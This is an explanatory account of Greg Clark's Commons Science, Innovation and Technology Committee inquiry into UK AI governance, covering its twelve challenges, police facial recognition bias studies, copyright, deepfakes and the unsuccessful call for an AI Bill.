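# Greg Clark and the Commons committee's twelve challenges of AI governance

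## Greg Clark, his committee and its AI inquiry

Greg Clark is a British Conservative politician who was an MP from 2005 to 2024. From 2020, with one short break, he chaired what is now the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Between October 2022 and May 2024, the committee studied how the UK should govern artificial intelligence (AI). In its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the committee named twelve challenges that any system of AI governance must meet and asked the government for an AI Bill. In its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), it proposed an answer to each challenge and advised the next government to be ready to legislate.

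### Clark's career

UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page for Clark lists him as minister for universities and science from July 2014 to May 2015. After a year in charge of local government, he became business secretary in July 2016, leading a department that then also covered energy, industrial strategy and science. He lost that job three years later, when Boris Johnson became prime minister. In September 2019 he voted against the government to stop the UK leaving the European Union without a deal, and the Conservatives removed him from the parliamentary party for eight weeks. When he became the committee's chair on 29 January 2020, he had therefore run part of the policy he would now examine and had shown that he would vote against his own party.

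Clark's time as chair was interrupted in 2022 by a brief return to the cabinet, though according to some biographical accounts he kept the chair throughout. He became secretary of state for levelling up, housing and communities on 7 July, as Johnson's government was collapsing. UK Parliament dates the end of his first term as chair to 13 July, so on paper he held both jobs for six days, and the start of his second term to 11 October. Times Higher Education wrote that Clark had stepped down, and Research Professional News reported at the time that Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party and Aaron Bell, a Conservative, would act as interim chairs.

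Clark left the cabinet on 6 September and regained the chair. The Commons divides committee chairs among the parties, and this one belonged to the Conservatives. All MPs may vote for a chair, but only members of the party that holds it may stand. Clark was the only nominee, according to the committee's notice of the result, *Greg Clark MP elected Chair of Science and Technology Select Committee*, in which he also thanked Bell and Monaghan for steering the committee in his absence.

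The committee took its present name in 2023, after the government set up a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The transcript of a hearing on 22 February 2023, House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), has the old name, but the interim report, which went to print that July, has the new one. *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* (Jones, 2026) reported that Andy Burnham scrapped the department when he became prime minister in July 2026 and moved science to the business secretary. The committee kept its name, and two months later the science minister's letter (McDonald, 2026) was addressed to the chair of the "Science, Innovation and Technology Committee", by then the Labour MP Chi Onwurah.

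### What a select committee can and cannot do

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a government department and makes recommendations the government need not accept. This one examines the department's spending, administration and policy, and also checks that decisions across government rest on sound scientific evidence. Its powers come from the standing orders of the House of Commons, chiefly number 152, and allow it to call for witnesses and documents, hire specialist advisers and travel. It cannot make or amend a law, spend public money on a policy or give orders to ministers. It relies on publicity and on a convention that the government answers each report in writing within about two months. The government took eleven weeks to answer the interim report, responding on 16 November 2023 according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* record.

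A committee report is a collective text. The staff prepare a draft for the chair, who puts it to a meeting, and the members go through it paragraph by paragraph. Any member can propose an amendment and force a vote, and the formal minutes then record how each member voted. The chair votes only to break a tie, but he has a good deal of influence because he brings the draft and speaks for the committee in public. Even so, the final wording is what a majority would accept. Clark's personal views are in his speeches, his questions to witnesses and the comments that the committee's press notices print under a separate heading.

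At the time of both reports, the committee's eleven members were six Conservatives, four Labour MPs and one from the Scottish National Party. It was asking a Conservative government for a bill that ministers had not promised, and because the committee had a Conservative majority and chair, the request is hard to dismiss as opposition politics.

Eight of the committee's eleven members met on 19 July 2023 to finalise the interim report. Clark chaired the meeting, which four other Conservatives and three Labour members attended. They agreed to all 124 paragraphs and the summary. The minutes record no votes or amendments, so nobody present objected to any passage strongly enough to press the point. The minutes do not record what the three absent members thought.

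### The AI white paper

The inquiry began before the government had published the white paper, a formal statement of policy, that it would mainly examine. In July 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had proposed a "pro-innovation" framework for regulating AI, as Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance* recounted, and ministers promised the white paper by the end of the year. It appeared on 29 March 2023.

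Ministers chose to regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. Under that approach a program that reads medical scans is a matter for the medical regulators, and one that trades shares is a matter for the Financial Conduct Authority, even if the same kind of model sits underneath both. To keep the regulators roughly in step, the white paper gave them five principles:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and withstand misuse or attack.
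- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out that AI is in use and, to a fitting degree, how it reaches its results.
- Fairness: a system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for what a system does.
- Contestability and redress: people whom a decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

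None of the five principles had legal force. Each regulator was to work out what they meant in its own field, using its existing powers. Ministers did not plan to introduce an AI law immediately. They said only that they expected to introduce a due regard duty "when parliamentary time allows". This would legally require regulators to take the principles into account.

Ministers also promised six central support functions, which the government would run at first. According to the committee's summary, these would monitor how well the framework was working, assess AI risks across the economy, look ahead for new developments and gaps in regulation, support trial schemes for new products, inform businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those of other countries.

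The timetable was odd because regulators would have started work before most of the arrangements for coordinating them were in place. They were to receive the principles and some initial guidance within six months, and to publish their own guidance within a year. The first version of the central functions and a draft register of AI risks were due only after twelve months or more. Ministers also conceded in the white paper that some regulators had "limited capacity and access to AI expertise".

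In its interim report, the committee welcomed the white paper as "an initial effort". The members thought it sensible to begin with existing regulators, because setting up a new one takes years. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, had told them that fitting the rules to the context had many advantages and that the hard part would be putting the principles into practice. The members also judged that the approach was already at risk of falling behind the technology, only months after the white paper's publication.

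### The inquiry

The committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, nine days after Clark's return and, as UKAuthority noted, hours before Liz Truss resigned as leader of the Conservative Party. It set out to examine AI's effects on different parts of society and the economy, whether and how the state should regulate AI, and the government's proposals. The UK Parliament page for the inquiry listed concerns about biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decisions.

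The deadline for written evidence was 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The public debate about AI had therefore changed since the inquiry was planned, and the first hearing reflected this. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told members that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, had improved far beyond what people had thought possible in so short a time. Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked him whether "we should be frightened of it or not".

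Nine hearings followed one another over eleven months, with a long gap in the middle, and the final report lists everyone who appeared.

| Hearing | Witnesses | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2023 | Two Oxford AI researchers; the trade body techUK; the medical AI firm Jiva.ai | 4 |
| 22 February 2023 | BT, Google and Microsoft; two computer scientists | 9 |
| 8 March 2023 | The drug-discovery firm Exscientia; two professors of medical AI | 12 |
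| 29 March 2023 | A professor who works on learning; two assessment specialists; a science teacher | 16 |
| 10 May 2023 | UK Music; the performers' union Equity; two specialists in intellectual property law | 20 |
| 24 May 2023 | The Metropolitan Police; the National Physical Laboratory; the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | 24 |
| 25 October 2023 | The communications, competition, data protection and financial regulators; the forum that coordinates them | 29 |
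| 8 November 2023 | Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative at the AI Safety Summit; a senior civil servant | 31 |
| 13 December 2023 | Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary; her department's top official | 33 |

When the committee set out its twelve challenges and called for a law, it had questioned 24 people in this inquiry, none of them a minister or the head of a regulator. It had received written evidence from bodies including the Information Commissioner's Office, several health regulators and two government departments. But it did not question the bodies that would have to apply the white paper until the autumn, after it had published the challenges. After those sessions, the members had much more to say in their final report about regulators' money, staff and powers.

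The written evidence came from a broad range of contributors, including Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, trade unions, the Nutrition Society and a group called Pupils 2 Parliament. The published list has 103 entries in the interim report and 112 in the final one. Neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic is on either list, and neither sent a witness. Members met private companies, public bodies and research institutions on a visit to Boston and Washington, and also visited European Union institutions in Brussels. But on the most advanced models, the inquiry's public record relies heavily on academics, officials and two large firms with products to sell.

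### Two reports and an election

The committee published its interim report on 31 August 2023, before it had finished taking evidence. It explained that it wanted its first findings out because the speed of recent development had made the debate over regulation "less theoretical, more significant, and more complex". The timing also mattered politically, because the government was about to decide which laws to propose in the next session of Parliament, the last before a general election.

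ChatGPT wrote the first paragraph of the interim report, as the committee disclosed in the second. In response to a request for a 100-word introduction to a select committee report on the governance of AI, it produced a paragraph about a "new era of transformative technologies" and a report that "delves into the multifaceted landscape of AI governance". The committee acknowledged that the paragraph captured some of the inquiry's main themes, and took it as proof that AI was now an everyday technology but "not yet a perfect substitute" for the old way of doing things. The paragraph described the report as a "comprehensive analysis" of existing rules, a common claim in such introductions, although the committee was offering initial findings from a half-finished inquiry.

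The committee published its final report in a hurry because the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced on 22 May 2024 that a general election would be held on 4 July. The Commons would sit for only two more days. Select committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves, so a report not published by then would have been left for a future committee to revive or drop. The members met on 23 May and published the report on 28 May, two days before dissolution, addressing their conclusions to the next government.

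According to the minutes in the final report, five Conservatives attended that last meeting, with Stephen Metcalfe in the chair. They agreed 211 paragraphs without a recorded vote. Clark is not listed as present, so he did not formally help to adopt the document often known as his report. The election is the most likely reason that he and the opposition members were absent, since MPs were leaving for their constituencies or clearing their offices, and there is no known evidence of a quarrel. But the cross-party agreement behind this report is less well documented than the agreement behind the first, when three Labour members were present.

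Clark publicly supported the report. The press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, gives his comments under their own heading, apart from the committee's findings. He called the outgoing government "active and forward-looking on AI" but worried that British regulators had too little money compared with the companies they faced. A Labour government formally responded to the report in January 2025, by which time the committee had a new chair.

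Clark had by then left the Commons. He had decided not to stand again (Research Professional News, 2024), and he ceased to be an MP when Parliament was dissolved on 30 May 2024. Since October 2024 he has been the first executive chair of Warwick Innovation District, a company the University of Warwick set up to promote research collaboration in its region. He also sits on the government's Industrial Strategy Advisory Council.

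## Eleven challenges, from bias to international coordination

When the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee drew up its challenges in 2023, it looked back at two earlier technologies. Social media had spread for some 20 years before governments took serious steps against its harms, and Parliament was still debating the Online Safety Bill that summer. Britain had done better with fertility treatment and embryo research, which it regulated after an expert inquiry, the Warnock Report of 1984. The members wanted AI policy to keep up in the same way but admitted that the best responses were not always obvious yet. They described the problems first and left their answers, which they called a "starter for ten", to the final report.

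| Challenge | The problem as put in 2023 | The answer proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bias | AI can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable | Independent tests before deployment; regular publication of figures on bias |
| 2. Privacy | AI can identify people and use their information in ways the public does not want | Detailed guidance from each regulator, with penalties or bans for breaches |
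| 3. Misrepresentation | AI can fabricate a person's behaviour, opinions or character | A crime of making sexual deepfakes without consent; penalties for platforms slow to remove election deepfakes |
| 4. Access to data | The most powerful AI needs very large datasets, which few organisations hold | Action against abuses of market power; a National Data Bank of anonymised public data |
| 5. Access to compute | Powerful AI needs computing power that few organisations can get | Clear terms of access to public supercomputers; a study of a National Compute Cluster |
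| 6. Black box | Some AI cannot explain its results | Acceptance that full explanation is impossible; priority for testing outputs |
| 7. Open source | Open code may help transparency and innovation; closed code may concentrate power but make harms easier to regulate | A market with room for both; public bodies buy whatever suits the task |
| 8. Copyright | Some AI uses other people's work, and policy must establish and enforce their rights | Payment for past infringement, licences for future use and probably a new authority |
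| 9. Liability | It is unclear whether developers or providers answer for harm that others do with their AI | Guidance on existing law, and new statutes where appropriate |
| 10. Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | A review of future skills and employment; retraining, starting with education in schools |
| 11. International coordination | AI is global, so its governance must be too | Dialogue and shared good practice, without a global regime |

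Some of these answers would change the law or create a public body, but others come close to restating the problem. On privacy, for example, the committee asked regulators and users of AI to keep "the right balance" between privacy and the technology's benefits, and added that this would depend on the context.

In 2023 the dispute over open-source AI was partly about safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned that it would one day be quite easy to do great harm with a powerful open model. In 2024 the committee treated open source mainly as a competition issue and was content for the market to offer both open and proprietary models. Yet the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that fights child sexual abuse material online, had told the committee that offenders were making such images mostly with open-source tools. The charity wanted more oversight of open models before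 their release, which a diverse market does not provide. The committee asked the government how it would equip police and regulators to respond to such material, but that would help only after the images had been made.

In November 2023 the Conservative government said it agreed with the twelve challenges, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*, and pointed to work already under way. The Labour government's reply in January 2025 was similar. Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, counted 62 recommendations in the final report and found that ministers had answered those on the specific challenges largely by listing what departments and regulators were doing. The closest match between a proposal and later policy is on data. In their response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, also published in January 2025, ministers promised a National Data Library to open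 public data to researchers and innovators, but left the details for later.

### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software measures each face and scores how closely it resembles each picture on the list. If a score reaches the match threshold, which the police can set, the system alerts officers. A lower threshold identifies more of the people on the list but also flags more people who are not on it.

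Lindsey Chiswick, director of intelligence at the Metropolitan Police, told the committee in May 2023 that the force had used the technology six times that year, including at the coronation of King Charles III. It had produced four true alerts and no false ones. Officers made two arrests and decided that arrests were unnecessary in the other cases.

In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) measured how often the same software makes mistakes. Tony Mansfield works at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. In the summer of 2022 he sent about 400 volunteers through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff, and later replayed the video against 178,000 police photographs of other people. Police watchlists are far shorter, so he scaled the false alert rates to a list of 10,000. Each error rate is based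 on about 4,000 walks past the cameras.

| Match threshold | People on the list whom the software recognised | False alerts, list of 10,000 | Volunteers wrongly matched, list of 178,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | Fewer than 1 in 25,000 | None |
| 0.60 | 89% | About 1 in 6,000 | 4 Asian, 3 Black, 0 White |
| 0.56 | 94% | About 1 in 1,500 | 8 Asian, 22 Black, 3 White |

(The 0.60 row reflects slightly looser face-detection settings.) Black volunteers made 29% of the walks, but at 0.56 they were two-thirds of the people whom the software wrongly matched. Mansfield found this imbalance too large to be explained by chance.

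At a threshold of 0.60, the software's default, Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, and he advised police to stay at or above that level where they could. But the software wrongly matched only seven people at that setting, none of them White, and a sample that small can reveal only a very large difference. He also estimated false alert rates from still photographs, using a watchlist modelled on the Met's arrest data. At 0.60, the estimated rate was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men and below 1 in 10,000 for White men.

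The Met's six deployments cannot settle this. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in 6,000 people, a total crowd of 6,000 would produce no false alerts 37% of the time, and a crowd of 18,000 about 5% of the time. The committee printed no crowd figures, so its readers could not tell how good a result zero false alerts was. Mansfield expected one or two false alerts a day with crowds like those in his study, so six days without any would be surprising unless the Met had smaller crowds, shorter watchlists or a higher threshold. The deployments also cannot show whether false alerts fall equally on all groups, because there were none to compare. The four true alerts do not show how many people on the watchlists walked past unnoticed. In the study, the software missed about one in nine at a threshold of 0.60.

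Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objected that the Met had not always stayed at 0.60. The committee recorded that the group had seen documents showing the force often went lower, and as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. Mansfield had told the members he believed the Met had not been using the settings at which the software was biased. Both statements can be true if he meant recent practice. Earlier versions of the software were less accurate, with a false alert rate of about 1 in 1,000, so his tests of the 2022 version are a poor guide to how biased those first deployments were.

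Big Brother Watch (2023) objected to more than the accuracy of live facial recognition, which it called "suspicionless mass surveillance". Raising the threshold would not address that objection, because the cameras would still scan the faces of people whom nobody suspects. Chiswick said the force was not on "a fishing expedition" and considered whether each deployment was necessary and proportionate. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee that, without comprehensive regulation, nobody could guarantee that police systems would be accurate enough or that their use would stay proportionate.

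In 2024 the committee proposed independent tests before any deployment and regular public figures on bias, similar to the figures large British employers must publish every year on the difference between men's and women's average pay. Publishing the figures is meant to put pressure on an organisation even without a fine.

A case from 2025 supports the demand for early testing. Police forces use different software to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and they run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the UK government's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reported a trial against a smaller set of 180,000 photographs. Among people who were not in the set, searches at a threshold of 0.8 produced false matches for 0.04% of White people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The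 rate for Black women was 9.9%. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software missed about one in twelve of the people it should have found.

Police had been able to search the database by face since 2013, but the government did not commission this test until the winter of 2023. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) criticised an "in-built bias". Ministers replied that trained staff check every match before anyone acts on it. The UK government says it also bought a replacement and asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter.

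The same results show a weakness in the comparison with pay gaps. Employers calculate a pay gap from their payrolls by a fixed formula, whereas a bias figure depends on the threshold, the photographs and the size of the database. The National Physical Laboratory found that, with no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches. A supplier free to choose its conditions could publish that number and leave out the others. The threshold also mattered when the laboratory tested a newer live system in *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, which found no significant ethnic or other demographic differences at the two higher of the three settings considered. A duty to publish bias figures would need to specify how the test is run as well as when the results are due. In its reply of January 2025, as Whittaker summarised it,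 the government instead pointed to measures such as a public register of the AI systems that public bodies use.

### The black box

Mansfield could measure bias without knowing how the software worked, and the committee later recommended the same method for AI in general. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, learns by adjusting a very large number of internal values until its answers are good. Programmers do not write the rules it ends up with, and they cannot find those rules by reading the values.

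Witnesses disagreed in 2023 about how much the opacity of AI systems matters. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, told the committee that it was "a counsel of despair" to suggest that future systems would inevitably be black boxes. He wanted society to demand that developers show at least some of the process behind an output. Andrew Hopkins, chief executive of the drug-discovery firm Exscientia, denied that his company's models were black boxes and said that tracing a prediction back to its data was vital in science. A group of researchers and doctors in Birmingham pointed out that other parts of medicine are fairly opaque too. They thought explanations were desirable but not essential if a treatment had proved safe and effective.

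In its final report, the committee sided with the Birmingham group and went further, asserting that the workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable". The expert paper it quoted, written for the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, made the weaker claim that researchers "currently cannot" explain them in a way that people can understand. The committee's recommendation was more careful than the heading. It said that regulators should put testing first but still try to establish how a model reached its outputs.

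Clark's own statement, in the committee's press notice, was about bias in "some AI models". He warned that "biases may not be detectable in the construction of models" and wanted more testing of outputs for unacceptable consequences. That is a narrower claim than saying AI models can never be understood, and the facial recognition studies support it. They also show that output tests catch only the faults somebody thought to look for. Mansfield found a bias because he recorded each volunteer's ethnicity and tried thresholds below the default. If he had tested only at 0.64, he would have found no false matches.

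Research inside the AI companies has since partly supported both sides. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models was moving away from trying to explain them fully and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, as the committee expected. But the team was making progress in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already used such tools as a basis for monitoring its models, though they were not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Some of the information about process that Shadbolt had asked for is therefore now available. The committee was right to put testing first, but a regulator that took its heading literally would ignore a second, improving source of evidence.

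In its final report, the committee also wanted trained people to check every algorithmic decision that affects someone's rights, such as a refusal of insurance, and wanted those affected to be able to challenge it. But it warned in the summary that a "human in the loop" may be unable to oversee a powerful model adequately. A reviewer who cannot see the reasons for a decision can compare it with the facts of the case, but may struggle to explain to the person affected why it went against them.

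### Copyright and deepfakes

To train a model, developers copy large amounts of text, music and images, much of it under copyright. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, head of the trade body UK Music, told the committee in 2023 that he had no evidence of AI companies asking for licences. Since 2014, UK law had allowed researchers to mine copyright works by computer for non-commercial purposes. In 2022 ministers proposed extending this exception to any purpose, including commercial AI, but withdrew the proposal in February 2023 after creative businesses protested. A group representing libraries and archives regretted the withdrawal, arguing that it would hold back British research and the wider economy. The government's Intellectual Property Office then tried to broker a voluntary code between the AI and creative industries, but failed.

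In 2024 the committee thought any solution would inevitably begin with developers paying a financial settlement for works they had already used without permission. They would need licences for future training, on terms that the two industries would negotiate. A new authority would most likely run the scheme. If the parties could not agree, the committee thought the government should work with other countries to impose an arrangement. It would need their help because UK copyright law covers copying done in the UK, and most of the largest developers are based elsewhere.

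The members did not suggest how large the settlement should be, who would share it or how an author could prove that a model had learned from a particular book. They also wrote of "past infringements", assuming a finding that the courts had yet to make in cases such as the New York Times's claim against OpenAI and Microsoft. But the government's reading of the law supported them. According to Mishcon de Reya's *UK government commits to developing AI or copyright code of practice*, ministers held that AI copying infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception allows it.

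Labour at first took a different course, consulting in late 2024 on letting developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out (SCL, *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026). The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the plan. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then required ministers to report on their progress. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2025), published an update that December promising to support both AI and the creative industries, and the full report followed on 18 March 2026.

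In it, the government dropped its preference for the opt-out, and it confirmed the change in May. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, welcomed this in the committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). She described the UK market in AI licences as "emerging" and said the government now had to create the right conditions for it. Rights holders had defeated the exception but had not won a system of payment. The committee had strongly favoured licensing, but its five main recommendations, listed in Wiggin's *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, included neither a settlement for past use nor a new authority. It did ask for a rule that developers disclose what they train on, without which few authors could know whether they had a claim.

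The Lords also wanted protection against "digital replicas", AI copies of a person's voice or appearance. This demand links copyright to the misrepresentation challenge. Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* described the government's next steps on replicas and a taskforce on labelling AI-made content. The taskforce's interim report was due in autumn 2026.

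Parliament has largely done what the committee asked on sexual deepfakes. In May 2024 the committee welcomed an amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill that would have made it a crime to create such images without consent, and told the next government to introduce something similar if the bill ran out of time. The bill ran out of time because of the election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The committee also wanted regulators to hold senior leaders personally liable at platforms that were slow to act on election deepfakes. It made that demand after fake recordings of Keir Starmer and Sadiq Khan had circulated widely, and five weeks before polling day, too late for any new rule to affect the campaign.

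### International coordination

The two reports differ most openly on international coordination. In 2023 the committee wrote that building rules for AI "must be an international undertaking". Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, had told it that countries face very similar problems and would benefit from shared principles. Nine months after that report, the committee was "unconvinced" that a global regime was realistic or desirable.

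The committee doubted that international coordination was realistic because states are competing over AI. It gave the example of G42, an AI developer in the United Arab Emirates. In December 2023 G42's chief executive said the company would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers to protect its links with American partners, and the following April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The committee quoted the Financial Times, which saw the deal as part of an American effort to stay ahead of China. The committee's argument is that governments that treat AI as a contest will not accept common rules that might lose them their lead. G42 is good evidence that states are competing but weaker evidence that they will reject common rules, since rivals sometimes agree on safety rules because they fear each other. The final report noted that China had signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit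 in 2023.

The members said less about why a global regime would be undesirable. They rejected "harmonisation for harmonisation's sake" and suggested that differences between national rules might be a sign of healthy economic competition. Elsewhere in the final report they defended the UK's right to its own approach and saw faults in both the American and European ones. This is a reasonable case for letting countries regulate medical software or recruitment tools in their own ways, but it is much less convincing for harms that cross borders. The committee itself wanted the government to enforce a copyright settlement "in co-operation with its international partners", and a country with looser rules could undercut it by attracting the developers.

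The change is smaller than it sounds, because coordination does not require a single regime. In 2024 the members still wanted summits to set up lasting channels for discussing safety risks and to spread good practice. They also noted that 27 countries had just agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. Labour's reply in January 2025 took the same middle course. According to Whittaker's summary, ministers promised to keep working with other countries through the summits and to support industry-led technical standards.

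## The call for an AI law and what became of it

In its interim report, the committee asked ministers to include an AI Bill in the King's Speech of November 2023, which would open a session of Parliament and list the laws the government planned to introduce. Ministers declined. The Labour government that followed promised a larger law but had not passed it by December 2026.

### The argument of 2023

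The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee based its case on the white paper, in which ministers had said they expected to place a due regard duty on regulators. The committee thought this commitment alone justified a "tightly-focussed AI Bill".

The rest of the argument was about timing. The session starting in November 2023 would be the last before a general election, and the members thought that after the election a new law was unlikely until late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. The European Union was meanwhile finishing its AI Act, which they feared "could become the de facto standard and be hard to displace". *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press notice for the interim report, drew a parallel with GDPR, the EU data protection law whose approach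 other countries found difficult to depart from once it was established.

The members specified only one provision for the bill, the due regard duty. They left room for further requirements, such as new powers for regulators, and asked for a regulatory gap analysis to find out whether any were needed. They did not ask for a new regulator, a licence for developers or a ban on any use of AI. The duty would have been mild, because it would have required regulators to consider the principles properly but still let them decide that something else mattered more.

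Such a small bill would have done little to address the committee's largest fear. Companies follow EU rules because they want to sell in a large market and the EU can fine them. A British law requiring regulators to consider fairness would not have given those companies another standard to build to. The argument about timing was stronger, because ministers had said the duty was coming, the bill would be short, and the election would soon stop them from passing it.

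The formal recommendation was also less clear than the argument behind it. It asked ministers to confirm whether they would legislate "in the next Parliament", which would mean after the election. The members probably meant the next session, because they wanted to avoid a delay until after the election.

Clark's comment in the press notice was more cautious than the agreed text. He said that if the government wanted to go beyond talks, it might well need "greater urgency in enacting the legislative powers it says will be needed". He too relied on the government's stated intention and did not say what he thought an AI law should contain.

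### The government's refusal

On 4 July 2023, before the committee finished its report, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs, that "we can probably do lots of this without legislation". He thought it was too early to say which safeguards the country would need, and wanted to start by getting access to AI models and evaluating their safety. The committee quoted him in its report but still asked for a bill.

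The King's Speech contained no AI Bill. In its written reply of 16 November 2023, the government said that "rather than rushing to legislate" it wanted to learn about the models' capabilities and risks while it considered what to do. The law firm Bristows' *AI Governance Update* noted that the government was also setting up a central team to assess AI risks.

Clark questioned the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, four weeks later. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee transcript, he asked how a one-clause bill on the due regard duty could stifle innovation. She replied that regulators had to follow the law anyway and that the principles were only a starting point. He asked what would be wrong with making regulators consider "the Government's own principles". Donelan thought a bill on that one aspect of AI would be "very peculiar". Clark took this to mean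 that she had a broader law in mind than the one described in the white paper. She would not say what it might contain or when it would come, although she accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate.

Donelan's best argument was that legislation would be too slow. She said that a law takes about a year on average and that developers would release their next models within six months, whereas the government's new AI Safety Institute could already evaluate models. This is a good reason to start testing without waiting for a law, but it does not explain why ministers could not also pass a short bill. She also never said how the duty would harm innovation. She suggested, more convincingly, that such a bill would leave out most of the subject, but ministers had known that when they announced the duty in the white paper.

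### From a bill to a list of triggers

Ministers published their response to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 6 February 2024. They kept the principles non-statutory because this offered "critical adaptability". They said they would legislate on the most capable general-purpose models only if they found that existing safeguards were no longer adequate and that a targeted remedy was available. They would also consider whether they could rely on developers to carry out voluntary measures and whether existing legal powers were enough.

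Clark welcomed the government's response in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step towards addressing AI governance*. He was pleased that ministers had agreed to the gap analysis, and noted their acknowledgement that "AI-specific legislation may be required in future". He said the interim report had suggested that this "may be the case", but the committee had actually said there should be a bill in the coming session. Clark now thought it right for the government to keep the matter under review.

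The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took a similar position in its final report that May. It advised the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if regulators' work, existing law and developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It asked ministers to say more about the criteria that would trigger a law, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. It also recommended that ministers report to Parliament every quarter on how well their approach was working and whether AI had met the criteria.

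In his comment on the final report, Clark said the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if any regulators turned out to "lack the statutory powers to be effective". This is narrower than the committee's test, which could also justify a law if regulators had all the powers they needed but developers broke their voluntary commitments. Clark's wording does not clearly cover that case.

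The election explains part of the change since 2023. By the time the committee met to agree its final report, Parliament had no time left to pass an AI Bill. A University of Southampton paper, *Government policy on AI* (2024), treated the report as the start of the committee's dialogue with the next government. Ministers had also accepted the gap analysis, so it made some sense to wait for its findings before deciding what a law should contain.

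But the members could still have asked the next government to put the due regard duty in its first King's Speech. In their chapter on legislation, they recalled their earlier demand for a bill but did not renew it. This was a retreat on the law itself, and timing does not fully explain it. They did ask for more scrutiny, because a minister who had published criteria and reported on them every three months would have found it harder to put off the question. The weakness was that ministers would choose the criteria and could set them too high for any likely event to meet.

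### Powers, coordination and £10 million

Without a new law, the UK depended on the regulators it already had. The four that gave evidence in October 2023, covering communications, competition, data protection and finance, told the committee that they were well placed to deal with AI. But Dame Melanie Dawes, chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom, wanted the government to look for gaps between them.

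At the December hearing, Donelan admitted that her department had not done a gap analysis as formally as Clark had in mind. Clark thought it should. Drawing on the Covid pandemic, he argued that the government should prepare systematically because it did not know where the threat from AI would come from. Sarah Munby, the department's top official, answered that the review was systematic but ongoing. Some regulators had first thought they needed new powers but changed their minds as they learned more. Data protection law already required fairness, for example, so companies needed guidance on how to comply when they used AI.

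Munby's answer is a serious argument against hurrying to legislate, because laws that set out the result a company must achieve can often cover technology nobody foresaw. But Parliament could not check whether she was right about each regulator unless the government published its analysis. The committee therefore told the next government to publish the analysis as soon as it could, and to introduce any legislation the analysis showed was needed.

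Coordination was a separate difficulty. A biased recruitment program, for instance, may break both data protection and equality law, which different bodies enforce. The four regulators already met in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but Clark pointed out that they had selected themselves and that AI affected many other regulators. The government had promised a steering committee of officials and regulators. The members wanted it to have authority to issue guidance and, "where necessary, direction", while respecting the regulators' independence, but did not explain how it could do both. Their more practical proposals were joint investigations, simpler referrals between regulators and better information sharing.

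The government offered £10 million to improve regulators' knowledge of AI, which the committee called "clearly insufficient". The committee divided the money equally among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked to publish their plans for AI. It calculated that each share, about £714,000, was equal to 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in the UK.

The comparison with Microsoft does not show how much money the regulators needed, because the company's turnover includes much besides AI and the regulators had their own budgets as well as the new funding. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £714,000 would pay for seven people for one year. That might be enough for a small regulator to write guidance, but a large one investigating a major developer could easily need more. By contrast, ministers had announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the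 AI Safety Institute.

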